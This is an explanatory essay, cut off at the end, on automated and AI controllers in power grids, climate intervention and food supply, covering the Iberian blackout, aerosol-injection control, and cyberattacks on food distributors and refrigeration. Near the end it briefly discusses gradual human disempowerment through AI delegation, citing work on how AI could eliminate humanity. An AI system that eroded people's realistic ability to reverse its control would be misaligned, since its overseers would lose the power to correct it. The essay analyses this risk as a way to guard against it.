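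Human operators were too slow in the last minute before the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, shows that about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the two countries would have fallen out of step even with much higher inertia, which more spinning rotors would have provided.

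The companies involved disagree about who was responsible. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said that its own reactors had worked correctly and that some generators had failed to control voltage as the rules required. In April 2026 Spain's regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and several power companies, according to Bialek.

### What the models left out

The transformer near Granada disconnected when the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV. This was below both the Spanish limit and the stricter European one, so an operator watching that voltage would have seen nothing wrong. The relay that disconnected the transformer was measuring the voltage on its other side. Albustami and Taha explain that standard grid-checking software calculates what line loads and transmission voltages would be once the grid has settled after a possible failure. It doesn't check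 whether relays inside power plants would disconnect equipment before then.

Operators also couldn't monitor most rooftop solar installations. Records from two manufacturers show that many of these switched off automatically as the voltage rose, so homes drew more power from the grid and the high-voltage lines carried even less. Large plants cut back in the minute before the Granada failure, and another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected for reasons the panel couldn't establish.

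The evening before the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, a power station in Andalusia became unavailable, and another unit replaced it overnight. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, recounts that the grid operator ran security assessments in the morning and decided that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. He also describes how hard it was for the investigating panel to obtain good data from Spanish companies. Anyone who wanted to train an automatic controller on this blackout would face the same gaps in the data.

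### Whether a learned controller would have done better

In the final minute, a learned controller would have needed fast equipment to control, and with that equipment a simple rule might have been enough. Portugal already required wind and solar plants to respond to voltage automatically. Bialek notes that Portugal had no voltage problems of its own and lost power because Spain did. The two grids differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the panel's simulations also indicate that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends that shunt reactors switch automatically and that plants respond to voltage, neither of which requires AI.

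A learned controller might have been more useful in the half hour before the collapse, when the operators fixed one problem and created another. But the controllers researchers have built so far could easily have done the same. Malik's shield measures safety by how far the most heavily loaded line is from its limit. In Spain, the lines carried less current as the voltage rose, so by that measure the grid would probably have looked safer as it approached collapse.

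The agent that Papadopoulos and colleagues trained might have made the same choices as the operators. According to Bialek, the standard ways to damp swings are to raise the voltage, connect more lines and reduce the flow between regions, and a program rewarded for damping would probably learn to do the same. The researchers keep the agent's voltage settings within 5 percent of normal, which means at most 420 kV on a 400 kV grid, but the voltage at Granada was also within that range.

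Both projects could add voltage and relays to their simulations now that the need is clear, but nobody knows whether a learned controller would have coped before anyone thought to include them. A person at least has some chance of noticing that the voltage is rising and asking why, although nobody stopped the rise that day.

A learned controller would also have to outperform conventional engineering methods. Albustami and Taha designed one that uses no machine learning. It calculates the voltage at each relay after a possible event and predicts which relays will act. They tested it on four standard test grids and a simulated 2,000-bus grid that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, and it flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the relays' response time. When data about a relay are missing, it reports that the plant can't be confirmed safe. These results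 also come from simulations, and the designers knew which kind of failure they were looking for.

A fair test would start with a reconstruction of 28 April that includes the relays and the rooftop solar. The controller would get only the measurements that operators had at noon, and its training data could not include a similar cascade. Researchers could then compare its performance with that of the operators, automatic reactors, and a method like Albustami and Taha's. Because the causes of many disconnections remain unknown, they would have to run hundreds of versions of the reconstruction with different assumptions. They would also need to test the controller on ordinary days and in other emergencies, since one that prevented this blackout by cutting exports every afternoon would be expensive and might cause problems in France.

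The panel has recommended that after any major event, grid operators across Europe save a common model of the grid as it was at that moment. This would make such tests easier. Over time the models would form a collection of real emergencies, and researchers could withhold some of them from the people who train the controllers.

The next step would be to run the controller in a real control room without letting it act. Engineers could compare its advice with what the operators did and see how it handles missing or false readings. But they couldn't see what effect its advice would have had, because the grid would respond only to the operators' actions. To find that out, the operators would have to let the controller control some equipment. They could reasonably start with a single bank of shunt reactors, with a fixed rule that takes over if the voltage leaves a narrow band.

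## Who would set the target for a managed climate, and whether it could be stopped

Engineers could first try a new grid controller on one bank of reactors, but any test of a climate controller with effects large enough to measure would affect everybody. Existing networks, such as Microsoft's Aurora and Europe's Destination Earth, only provide forecasts and advice.

To control the climate, a network would need a way to adjust it. Of the proposed methods, researchers have studied stratospheric aerosol injection most closely as a control problem. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 km up, where it turns into tiny droplets that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. Nobody has tried this on a scale that would alter the climate, so the evidence about controlling the climate this way comes from simulations.

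### A controller that acts once a year

MacMartin et al. (2013) simulated a controller with one target, the average temperature of the globe. That turned out to be too crude. Injecting near the equator, or dimming the sun evenly, tends to cool the northern hemisphere more than the southern, which can move the rain belts, and it leaves the poles too warm. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, therefore used three targets. Each is an average over the Earth's surface, but with different weights:

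| Target | Weight given to the temperature at each latitude | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | 1 everywhere | The whole planet warming |
| T1 | sin(latitude), which is negative in the south | The north warming more than the south |
| T2 | ½ × (3 sin²(latitude) − 1), which is negative near the equator | The poles warming more than the tropics |

If the northern hemisphere warmed by 1°C and the southern stayed the same, T0 would rise by 0.5°C, T1 would rise by 0.25°C and T2 wouldn't change.

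At the end of each simulated year, the software compares the three averages with their targets and sets the next year's injections at 30°S, 15°S, 15°N and 30°N. It uses a proportional-integral rule, which engineers also use in countless factories:

correction = *K*p × present error + *K*i × sum of all errors so far

*K*p and *K*i are constants the designers tune. Suppose greenhouse gases would keep the planet 1°C above its target, and each unit of injection cools it by 1°C the following year. With the first term alone and a *K*p of ½, the controller injects half a unit and the error falls to 0.5°C. It then injects only a quarter of a unit, and the error rises to 0.75°C. The error settles at 0.67°C, because this controller injects only while the planet is too warm. With the second term alone and a *K*i of ½, the error shrinks from 1°C to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on towards zero, while the accumulated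 total keeps the injections going. The real climate takes much longer than a year to respond, so a controller that used only the second term would tend to overshoot, like the car dealer. Adding the first term reduces the overshoot.

The targets also interfere with each other. Kravitz and colleagues estimated from earlier ten-year simulations that an even aerosol layer with an optical depth of 0.1, enough to scatter about a tenth of the light from an overhead sun, would cool the globe by about 0.5°C. The same layer would also lower T1 by 0.12°C and T2 by 0.05°C, which the software has to offset by changing how it divides the sulphur among the four latitudes.

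None of this needs advanced AI or great speed. The yearly calculation would fit in a spreadsheet, and a committee could spend weeks checking it before the aircraft took off. Requiring human approval would therefore have almost no drawbacks, unlike in grid balancing, which leaves no time for it.

### What the simulations held steady

Kravitz and colleagues met all three targets from 2020 to 2099 in a simulation with very high greenhouse gas emissions. In the last year, the controller set injections at 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The targets were annual averages, and the simulated summers were too cool and the winters too warm. A later set of 20 simulations, called GLENS, used the same approach.

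Because GLENS assumed such high emissions, Richter, Visioni and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system*, designed a more plausible set of simulations, ARISE-SAI. Emissions are moderate, injections start in 2035, and the controller is set to keep the planet about 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. The average of ten simulations stayed very close to all three targets, though individual simulations varied around them. Over most of the globe, the local temperature was within 0.5°C of the goal. The main exception was the northern North Atlantic, which remained too cool.

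Rainfall wasn't a target, and it fell in both projects. Cooling the planet by one degree by reducing sunlight lowers evaporation more than one degree of warming from carbon dioxide raises it, so a planet returned to its old temperature this way ends up drier. The changes in ARISE-SAI also varied by region, with northern South America, South Africa and the northern tip of Australia becoming drier and India becoming wetter. Ashby's law applies here too, because a controller with four injection rates can hold at most four independent quantities steady, which is far too few to control rainfall in every country.

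GLENS injected sulphur mostly at 30°N and 30°S, while ARISE-SAI injected it mostly at 15°S, where the amount rose from half a million tonnes a year in 2035 to 6 million in 2069. ARISE-SAI used a newer version of the same American climate model. Later work attributed the difference in injection latitudes mainly to how clouds and rain adjust to carbon dioxide, how the Atlantic's currents respond, and the different emissions.

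The controller found the right injections in each version without being given the differences between them, which is the main advantage of feedback. But planners who had relied on the older version would have built their main air bases at the wrong latitudes. Feedback also has limits. Henry (2023) compared the ARISE-SAI strategy in the American model and a British one, both of which will differ from the real climate, and considerable Arctic warming remained in the British one.

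### Planning the cooling with a simulator

A newer approach uses a simulator to plan ahead instead of waiting for errors to appear. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, warmed the oceans in a simplified climate model by 4°C, then had an optimiser cool five bands of ocean to return the air over land to its original temperature. The model is differentiable, so a single backward pass through its calculations shows how a small change in each band would alter the result. The optimiser picks the best settings for the next eight days, applies them, and starts again. It can't plan much further ahead because weather is chaotic. Its estimates got worse beyond two weeks and failed by about four.

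This removed 92 percent of the warming over land in two-year simulations. The more useful finding is that the side effects depended on the objective. When Dubey and colleagues set the optimiser to restore only the average land temperature, it concentrated the cooling on the equator and dried out the tropics. When they set it to restore the temperature pattern across the land as well, it spread the cooling more evenly, and rainfall returned almost to normal even though it wasn't part of the objective. This took only about 10 percent more cooling effort.

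These results don't show that a predictive controller would beat the yearly rule. Dubey and colleagues also held each band at its average strength, and this worked as well as changing it every eight days. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing a good pattern, not from continual adjustment. The optimiser could also set the sea surface temperature directly, whereas aerosols drift for months and the ocean responds slowly. Replaying the cooling plan in two AI-based climate models also gave good results, which suggests that the plan doesn't depend on the quirks of one simulator. But nobody has tried the method with aerosols and a full ocean.

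### Whose climate

Each of these controllers starts with target numbers that somebody chose. Kravitz and colleagues chose the climate of 2020, and Richter and colleagues chose the average for 2020 to 2039. A low-lying island might prefer the climate of 1850, while a country with frozen ports might be content with that of 2040. Kravitz and colleagues call deciding which objectives matter most "a task that we are not qualified to undertake".

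The choice of how to weight different regions when scoring a managed climate is political, even though it looks technical, because no computation can show which weighting is fair. Dubey and colleagues measure success by averaging over land area, which is a normal way to score a climate model but counts a square kilometre of empty tundra as much as one in the middle of Dhaka. If they weighted the average by population, the optimiser would allow larger errors in Siberia to reduce errors in Bangladesh. Weighting by crop value would favour other places.

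Countries that agreed on a global temperature could still disagree about how to reach it. Injecting aerosols into the stratosphere near the equator reduces tropical rainfall more than injecting them farther away. *The G2-SAI Experiment* (Lee et al., 2026) reran the ARISE-SAI climate simulations with the same temperature targets but a different injection strategy, and some features of the simulated climate differed significantly.

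Voting may not settle the matter either. Suppose three countries rank three strategies:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Equator | 30°N and 30°S | Four latitudes |
| Country B | 30°N and 30°S | Four latitudes | Equator |
| Country C | Four latitudes | Equator | 30°N and 30°S |

Countries A and C prefer the equator to 30°N and 30°S. A and B prefer 30°N and 30°S to the four latitudes. But B and C prefer the four latitudes to the equator. Whichever strategy is in use, two of the three countries would vote to replace it. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century. It doesn't arise with every set of preferences, but when it does, the outcome depends on who decides the order of the votes.

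A country that lost the argument over the target might act alone. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, discuss "counter-geoengineering", in which one country cancels another's cooling by warming the planet or neutralising the aerosols used to cool it. They think this threat might deter a country from cooling the planet without agreement, or might make international politics less stable.

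The proportional-integral rule could make such a conflict worse. Suppose one country wants the planet 1.0°C warmer than before industrialisation and another wants 1.5°C. Each uses only the second term, with the same *K*i of 0.4. The temperature settles halfway, at 1.25°C, leaving each country with an error of 0.25°C. Each adds this error to its total every year, so its effort grows by 0.1°C a year (0.4 × 0.25) for as long as the conflict lasts. After 20 years, each has added 2°C of cooling or warming to cancel the other's, though the temperature has barely changed. If the cooling country then had to stop, the planet would begin to warm very quickly.

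### What happens when the injections stop

Aerosols injected into the stratosphere drop out within a few years, but much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries. The injections offset warming without removing its cause, and if they stop suddenly, that warming returns. Researchers call this termination shock.

Parker and Irvine (2018) argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that termination shock is less likely than most people assume, because it would happen only if the cooling were large, ended suddenly and stayed off. They work out rough limits for all three conditions.

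In climate models, about half of the eventual temperature change arrives within ten years of a sudden change in sunlight or greenhouse gases. If people and ecosystems should face no more than 0.2°C of extra warming in a decade, the injections can offset about 0.4°C before a sudden stop becomes dangerous. If they were offsetting 2°C, about 1°C would return in the first decade after a stop, which is five times the fastest warming in an optimistic emissions scenario.

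Withdrawing the cooling slowly avoids the shock, but keeping the warming to 0.2°C a decade means taking 50 years to remove each degree of cooling. A programme that offset 2°C of warming would therefore need a century to shut down.

An accidental stop leaves some time for repairs, because the aerosols last about a year on average:

share of the aerosols left = *e*^(−years since the stop)

That gives 98 percent after a week, 92 percent after a month and 50 percent after a little over eight months. The planet also warms slowly. Parker and Irvine conclude that the temperature wouldn't have time to rise appreciably if the aircraft were flying again within a few months.

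They call the risk manageable mostly because of this delay. Large-scale cooling would take hundreds of aircraft, probably at airfields around the world, so a physical attack could hardly destroy them all. A cyberattack might disable the whole system at once, but a second fleet, kept ready and run separately, could replace it. By the highest estimates they found, the hardware would cost about $50 billion, plus $12.5 billion a year to run, which several countries could afford. Each of these countries would have a strong reason to prevent a shock, so none could end the cooling just by pulling out. A failure of the controller would matter even less, because pilots could repeat the previous year's injections while someone repaired the software.

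They make an exception for "the most extreme catastrophes", and critics of solar geoengineering focus on it. A nuclear war or a terrible pandemic could simultaneously stop the flights, kill the people who know how to resume them, and close the factories that make the parts. A backup fleet is little use if nobody can fly it for five years. The heat would then return when the survivors' harvests and governments had already failed. Risk researchers call such a danger latent because it does nothing in normal conditions and becomes serious when something else goes wrong.

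Both arguments can be right. Parker and Irvine mainly discuss how likely a shock is, while their critics worry more about how much worse it would make a disaster. The length of the programme matters to both. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe big enough to keep the aircraft grounded has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Over the century needed to withdraw 2°C of cooling, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. Backup aircraft would not lower that figure. Keeping the cooling small would reduce the damage, as would cutting emissions, which would leave less warming to offset.

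### Telling whether it works

A government might also want to stop the injections because it thinks they are causing harm. It would have trouble finding out whether they are, since temperatures and rainfall vary a great deal naturally.

This variation also causes the controller to make errors. In an El Niño year, warm water spreads across the tropical Pacific and raises the average global temperature. The controller can't distinguish this from greenhouse warming, so it increases the sulphur injection. Connolly, Prewett and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Internal Variability on the CESM2 Control Algorithm*, cite an estimate that El Niño and its cool counterpart, La Niña, account for 70 percent of the year-to-year variation in ARISE-SAI's injections. They also disconnected the controller from the simulation and fed it their own temperature maps. With the background warming expected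 in 2035, it calculated an injection of 0.43 million tonnes. When they added a moderate El Niño and a common Atlantic weather pattern, the amount rose 65 percent, to 0.71 million tonnes. With the warming expected in 2045, the same two patterns raised it by only 8 percent, from 1.44 to 1.56 million tonnes. The controller is therefore most prone to these errors in its first years, when the public would be watching most closely.

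A simple formula shows how long people might have to wait for an answer. If a quantity varies from year to year by σ, and the injections have shifted it by *d*, then the shift stands out clearly after about

years = (2σ ÷ *d*)²

This assumes that each year is independent and that people know what the average would have been without the injections. If a region's rainfall usually varies by 15 percent a year and the injections have cut it by 5 percent, the wait is 36 years. Halving the effect quadruples the wait.

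Researchers can shorten the wait by combining many measurements. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) trained software to identify which of five injection strategies was running in a simulated climate. All five started in 2035 and aimed for the same global temperature. Using temperature, rainfall and polar sea ice from around the world, the software could tell them apart with confidence after about 8 to 14 years. Its best accuracy was 87 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Global temperature alone was nearly useless because every strategy was holding it steady. Petchetti and Visioni also cite studies that detected a single known strategy within about a decade, and separated uncoordinated injections at seven different latitudes within about two years.

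Identifying the strategy would probably be harder in the real world. Petchetti and Visioni trained their software on two simulations of each strategy and tested it on a third from the same climate model. On the real Earth, there would be only one climate, with no second run for comparison, and the strategy in use might not be on the list. Even a correct identification wouldn't prove that the strategy had caused a particular drought, and a government facing angry farmers would be under pressure to act years before anyone could answer that question. Inspectors would also have to check what other countries were doing.

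It would be safest to look for problems while the programme was still small enough to switch off. If the cooling grew by 0.2°C a decade, it would take about 20 years to reach the 0.4°C at which a sudden stop becomes dangerous. Petchetti and Visioni's software needed 8 to 14 years to detect the effects of simulated programmes, but those programmes cooled the planet faster. They cut warming from about 1.5°C to 1.0°C in the first ten years and also offset new warming. A gentler programme would have weaker effects, and by the time anyone could measure them reliably, it might be too late to stop quickly without danger.

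## Whether people could take over when food systems fail

A climate programme becomes dangerous to stop once it is masking too much warming. A food system could become as hard to switch off if shops kept very little stock and workers forgot how to do the work without software. Part of the food question is easier to study, because cyberattacks have already cut food companies off from their software for days or weeks at a time.

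### Where software already decides

Software makes many of the routine decisions between the farm and the shop, though no single network runs the food supply. This table shows typical levels of authority, though companies differ.

| Task | What the software decides | Level of authority | What people need if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | How much of each product a shop receives | Act unless vetoed | Stock counts and suppliers' phone numbers |
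| Warehouse picking | Which goods to collect, from where, in what order | Act alone | A printed list of what is on each shelf |
| Routing | Which lorry visits which shops | Act after approval | Drivers and planners who know the area |
| Refrigeration | When to cool and when to melt the frost | Act alone | Controls on the machine itself |
| Farm machinery | Where a tractor steers and how much seed it drops | Act alone, with a driver on board | A driver who can plant a straight row |
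| Famine aid | Whether a drought is bad enough to release money | Act alone, under rules agreed beforehand | Officials with the authority to pay anyway |

Most of this is fixed-rule automation or forecasting. A reordering program estimates next week's yoghurt sales, subtracts the yoghurt already in the shop, and orders the difference.

In May 2024, a solar storm disrupted the satellite signals that guide tractors, and some farmers in the American Midwest stopped planting at the busiest time of the year. They could still steer by hand, but crooked rows would have caused trouble for months, because the machines that spray and harvest follow the same stored lines as the planter.

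In Malawi, people overruled the trigger for a drought insurance payment. The country had bought a policy from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that pays governments when a computer model of rainfall and crops shows a severe drought. The rains failed in the 2015–16 season and millions of people needed food aid, but the model estimated that too few were affected to justify a payment. According to ActionAid's *The Wrong Model for Resilience* (2017), the model assumed a slower-growing maize than many farmers had planted. Officials could correct this only because someone went and asked what farmers were growing. The agency then agreed to pay about $8 million, months after the government had declared an emergency. This was a failure of validation, since the trigger had followed its rules but the model behind it was wrong about the crop.

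### The risks of farming with AI

Tzachor, Devare and colleagues (2022) warn in *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities* that AI could spread through farming faster than anyone learns how it fails. Their first concern is that records of soil, weather and harvests are often patchy, especially for small farms and for crops that poor families grow to eat, so a model may give those farmers bad advice.

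Tzachor and colleagues also worry that a program designed to maximise this season's yield may meet that goal by recommending so much fertiliser and pesticide that they pollute rivers and damage the soil. Hackers could also corrupt the data or shut down sprayers, drones and robotic harvesters. Tzachor and colleagues want ecologists to help design these systems, and want the systems tested in "digital sandboxes", supervised settings where a failure does limited harm, before farms use them widely.

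The paper describes what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The worst attacks on food companies since it was published have hit warehouses and shops, where the computers were much more ordinary than those in a robotic harvester.

### A wholesaler without its computers

United Natural Foods (UNFI), a US wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and thousands of other shops, detected an intrusion on 5 June 2025, according to SecurityWeek. It was able to take some of its systems offline to contain the attack, but shortages followed.

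UNFI began processing orders by hand, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Grantham-Philips (2025) photographed empty shelves in New York on 10 June (*Cyberattack on Whole Foods supplier that left store shelves bare*). Three days later, UNFI (2025) said that most of its warehouses were shipping and receiving goods again, though it still couldn't take electronic orders. Most of its digital systems took about 10 days to come back even partly, and some shops tracked deliveries with pen and paper, according to The Record. Electronic ordering and invoicing returned about three weeks after the attack, according to Digitpatrox's *Whole Foods supplier UNFI restores core systems after cyberattack*.

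UNFI estimated that it lost $350–400 million in sales. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) adds that extra labour, spoiled food and inefficient manual work cost about $20 million.

These figures allow an estimate of how well people coped. UNFI had sold a little over $8 billion of goods in the previous quarter, or about $88 million a day, so it lost four to four and a half days' worth of sales. The company was working at 55 to 60 percent of normal if all of that loss fell in the first 10 days, or at around 80 percent if it was spread over three weeks. The estimate is crude because it counts dollars instead of meals and because some computers came back during the period, but people clearly kept a large part of the business going.

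It helped them a lot that people still drove the lorries, the warehouses still had power, and shops could try other suppliers. A wholesaler with driverless lorries and robotic warehouses would probably have managed much less.

Food can also get stuck when the lorries are running. In May 2025 criminals launched a cyber attack on Peter Green Chilled, which distributes chilled food to British supermarkets. ITPro's *Everything we know about the Peter Green Chilled cyber attack* reports that the company stopped processing orders, although its transport was unaffected. Almost a week later, one supplier still hadn't heard how the goods he had delivered to its warehouses would reach the shops. In Computer Weekly's *Retail cyber attacks hit food distributor Peter Green Chilled*, he says he could lose up to £100,000. The company seems to have lacked a usable record of what should go where.

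### How long the stocks last

A country doesn't need manual work to match the software. It needs manual work to be good enough, for long enough, that the shelves don't empty before the repair. Suppose shops hold enough stock for *s* days of normal sales, and people working by hand can deliver a fraction *m* of the normal supply. Every day customers take one day's worth and the lorries replace *m* of it, so the stock shrinks by 1 − *m*:

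days until the stock runs out = *s* ÷ (1 − *m*)

If manual supply runs at 60 percent of normal, stock has to cover the other 40 percent, so 3 days of stock lasts 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5 days. If the repair takes 10 days, as UNFI's partial recovery did, there is a shortage for the last 2.5 days. Lorries still bring 60 percent of the normal supply during those days, but that isn't enough for everyone.

By the same formula, avoiding a shortage with 3 days of stock would require manual supply at 70 percent of the normal level during a 10-day repair and 86 percent during a three-week repair.

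How customers behave matters as much as how the warehouse does:

| Situation, starting with 3 days of stock | Calculation | Stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual supply at 60 percent | 3 ÷ (1 − 0.6) | 7.5 days |
| The same, but worried shoppers buy 20 percent more | 3 ÷ (1.2 − 0.6) | 5 days |
| The same, but shops ration sales to 80 percent of normal | 3 ÷ (0.8 − 0.6) | 15 days |
| No deliveries for two days, then 60 percent | 2 + 1 ÷ 0.4 | 4.5 days |

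The last row would be the easiest to change through preparation. Two thirds of the stock is used up during the two days spent looking for phone numbers and working out a paper system.

A common guess is that food stocks would last three days. Resilience's *Could AI lead to the destruction of civilization?* (2026), an opinion piece, claims that most American communities have only three days of food in their shops and restaurants, but gives no source. Stocks also vary by food. Shops may have weeks of rice but barely a day or two of fresh milk, and most households have some food at home. A planner would have to estimate stocks separately for each kind of food, starting with those people can't replace, such as infant formula.

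### When the attack destroys the stock

The formula assumes that the food already in the shop is safe. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers in France attacked that food by taking over supermarket refrigeration. Freezers normally warm up for perhaps two hours a day to melt the frost inside them. Clubic's *Des pirates ont fait chauffer les frigos de supermarchés* reports that the hackers set this defrosting to run continuously at 50°C.

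Cyberattacks on refrigerators in France damaged about 700 sites and caused at least 15 fires, according to an official French report described in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). The report blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iranian officials called the accusations "baseless and biased" (ABC News, *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France*, 2026).

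None of this involved advanced AI. CBS News' *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets* quotes the Danish manufacturer Danfoss as saying that most of its affected controllers were old models that no longer received security updates. Supermarkets had connected them to the internet so that contractors could check temperatures remotely, and because of this nobody was near the freezers that night.

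Much of the loss therefore depended on how quickly staff noticed the attack. The manager of a supermarket near Bordeaux thought the attack there began at about 11 p.m. In ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*, he says that staff learned of it at 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stock room flooded by the sprinklers. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026) says the hackers disabled automatic alerts, but they can't have done so everywhere, because a monitoring team warned a manager in Normandy that morning. His equipment was running again later that day, but he had thrown out all his fresh food and expected to need nearly a week to restock, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*.

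Shoppers could easily go to another shop. France has about 10,000 supermarkets, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026), so roughly 93 percent of them escaped the attack. We can learn from it how individual stores cope, but very little about how a country would cope if most of its cold stores failed.

Repairs would also take longer in that case. Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés* reports that technicians have to inspect the equipment site by site, and that France's computer emergency team warned that a factory reset wouldn't be enough to secure a controller. Suppose 100 technicians can each clear two shops a day. They would finish 700 shops in three and a half days but need 50 days for 10,000, so the repair time measured in a small failure can be a very poor guide to a large one.

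### The blood that didn't spoil

A similar attack three weeks later went much better for its targets. Early on 2 November, someone changed the settings of cold rooms at three sites of the French national blood service. Clubic's *Des hackers de la honte ont réglé des chambres* relays a newspaper report that rooms meant to stay at −30°C received an order to heat to 110°C. The alarms worked, and an on-call technician saw the temperatures rising. Staff regained control of some units and shut down others, then moved the contents to other cold stores. The service said it lost no blood products, according to Aleteia's *Les chambres froides de l’Établissement français du sang victimes d’une cyberattaque* (2026).

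Staff could notice the problem and carry the plasma to another freezer, but they couldn't keep it frozen by hand. The blood service therefore needed an alarm that still worked, a person on duty, and spare freezer space. Supermarkets could copy the alarm and the staffing fairly cheaply. Spare freezer space for a whole supermarket costs much more, and a neighbouring store can't lend any if hackers have attacked it as well.

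### The ironies of automation

So far people have been able to step in partly because many of them did the work before the software did, or still do some of it. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a psychologist's paper about people who supervise chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft, explains why that ability may not last.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the machine and takes over when it can't cope. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a motivated person can't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The situations that require a takeover are also likely to be unusual, since the machine handles the usual ones, so the operator needs more skill than before but has had less practice.

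She distinguished manual skill from knowledge of how the plant works. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may become clumsy and over-correct, which makes a system with delays swing more, as with the car dealer's orders. Knowledge of the plant also fades if nobody uses it, and an operator who has just taken over needs time to work out what state the plant is in. She also observed that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and their successors wouldn't have those skills.

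Staff turnover makes this worse in a warehouse. Suppose 30 percent of the staff leave every year and a serious outage happens once in five years. Then only 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, of the people who handled the last outage will still be there for the next one. If better software cuts outages to one in ten years, the share falls to about 3 percent. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training people, because they will rarely have to step in.

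She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can only reproduce faults that its designers thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies as well as fixed responses.

### Measured loss of skill

Bainbridge argued mostly from psychology and experience in industry. One of the best-known recent measurements comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors at four Polish centres performed bowel examinations without AI after the centres had begun using it to highlight possible growths.

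They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a statistical uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

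This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of examination, and doctors may have used the AI for those most likely to have a growth. The doctors' workload also grew, from 795 examinations to 1,382, including 734 with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Lack of practice doesn't easily explain such a fast change, since the doctors still did nearly half their examinations unaided. They may have got used to waiting for the software to point something out, which would be more a change of habit than a loss of skill, and perhaps easier to reverse.

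Pilots show a different pattern. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems switched off. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without the moving map or recognising that an instrument had failed.

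If food workers resemble these pilots, they would remember how to load a lorry but forget how to decide what to put in it. Peter Green's difficulties fit that description, though they could just as easily have come from missing data. The studies cover only a few dozen doctors and pilots, and we can't tell from either how fast a wholesaler's planners would lose their knowledge. But they make it unsafe to assume that people who could run a system by hand in 2025 could still do it after ten years of not having to.

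### Switching off and doing without

A law or contract can give people the right to switch a system off, but whether they can live without it depends on their stocks, skills and equipment.

Owners of refrigeration controllers have the right to disconnect them from the internet and are largely able to manage without the connection. US agencies advised owners on 5 November to take them off the public internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reports that the number of exposed controllers of the affected types had by then fallen by 53 percent, which the security firm Censys thought was consistent with owners or providers disconnecting them. Freezers keep working without the internet, though the shop loses some convenience and someone may have to walk round with a thermometer. UNFI's ordering system was a harder case, because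 the company could switch it off at once but could manage without it only for a while, and at a high price.

Doing without a system permanently is harder still. People might want to do this if a food network worked perfectly but optimized for the wrong objective, such as the cheapest possible supply with hardly any reserves. They would then have to manage without it until they had built a replacement. If that took a year, 3 days of stock would last only if manual supply reached at least 99.2 percent of normal. Otherwise, they would have to keep the old network running, and trust it for another year, while they built the new one.

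*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have real decision rights, other options, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The danger comes when people have no realistic way to reverse it. In a food system, people could therefore be gradually disempowered if the fallback got a little worse each year, even if they kept every legal right to intervene.

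Operators could measure this by filling a day's orders with the software switched off. If UNFI ran its whole business by hand for one day a year and managed 60 percent of normal, it would lose about $35 million in sales, and ten years of that would cost as much as the attack did. A company that considered only its own sales might reasonably decide against it, although a long outage would also hurt shoppers. Rehearsing at one warehouse at a time would be far cheaper and would still measure *m*. A regulator could require that figure every year, along with the stock of each essential food and an honest estimate of the repair time, and refuse to let the operator automate further if the stock would run out before the repair was finished.

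## Whether connected systems fail together

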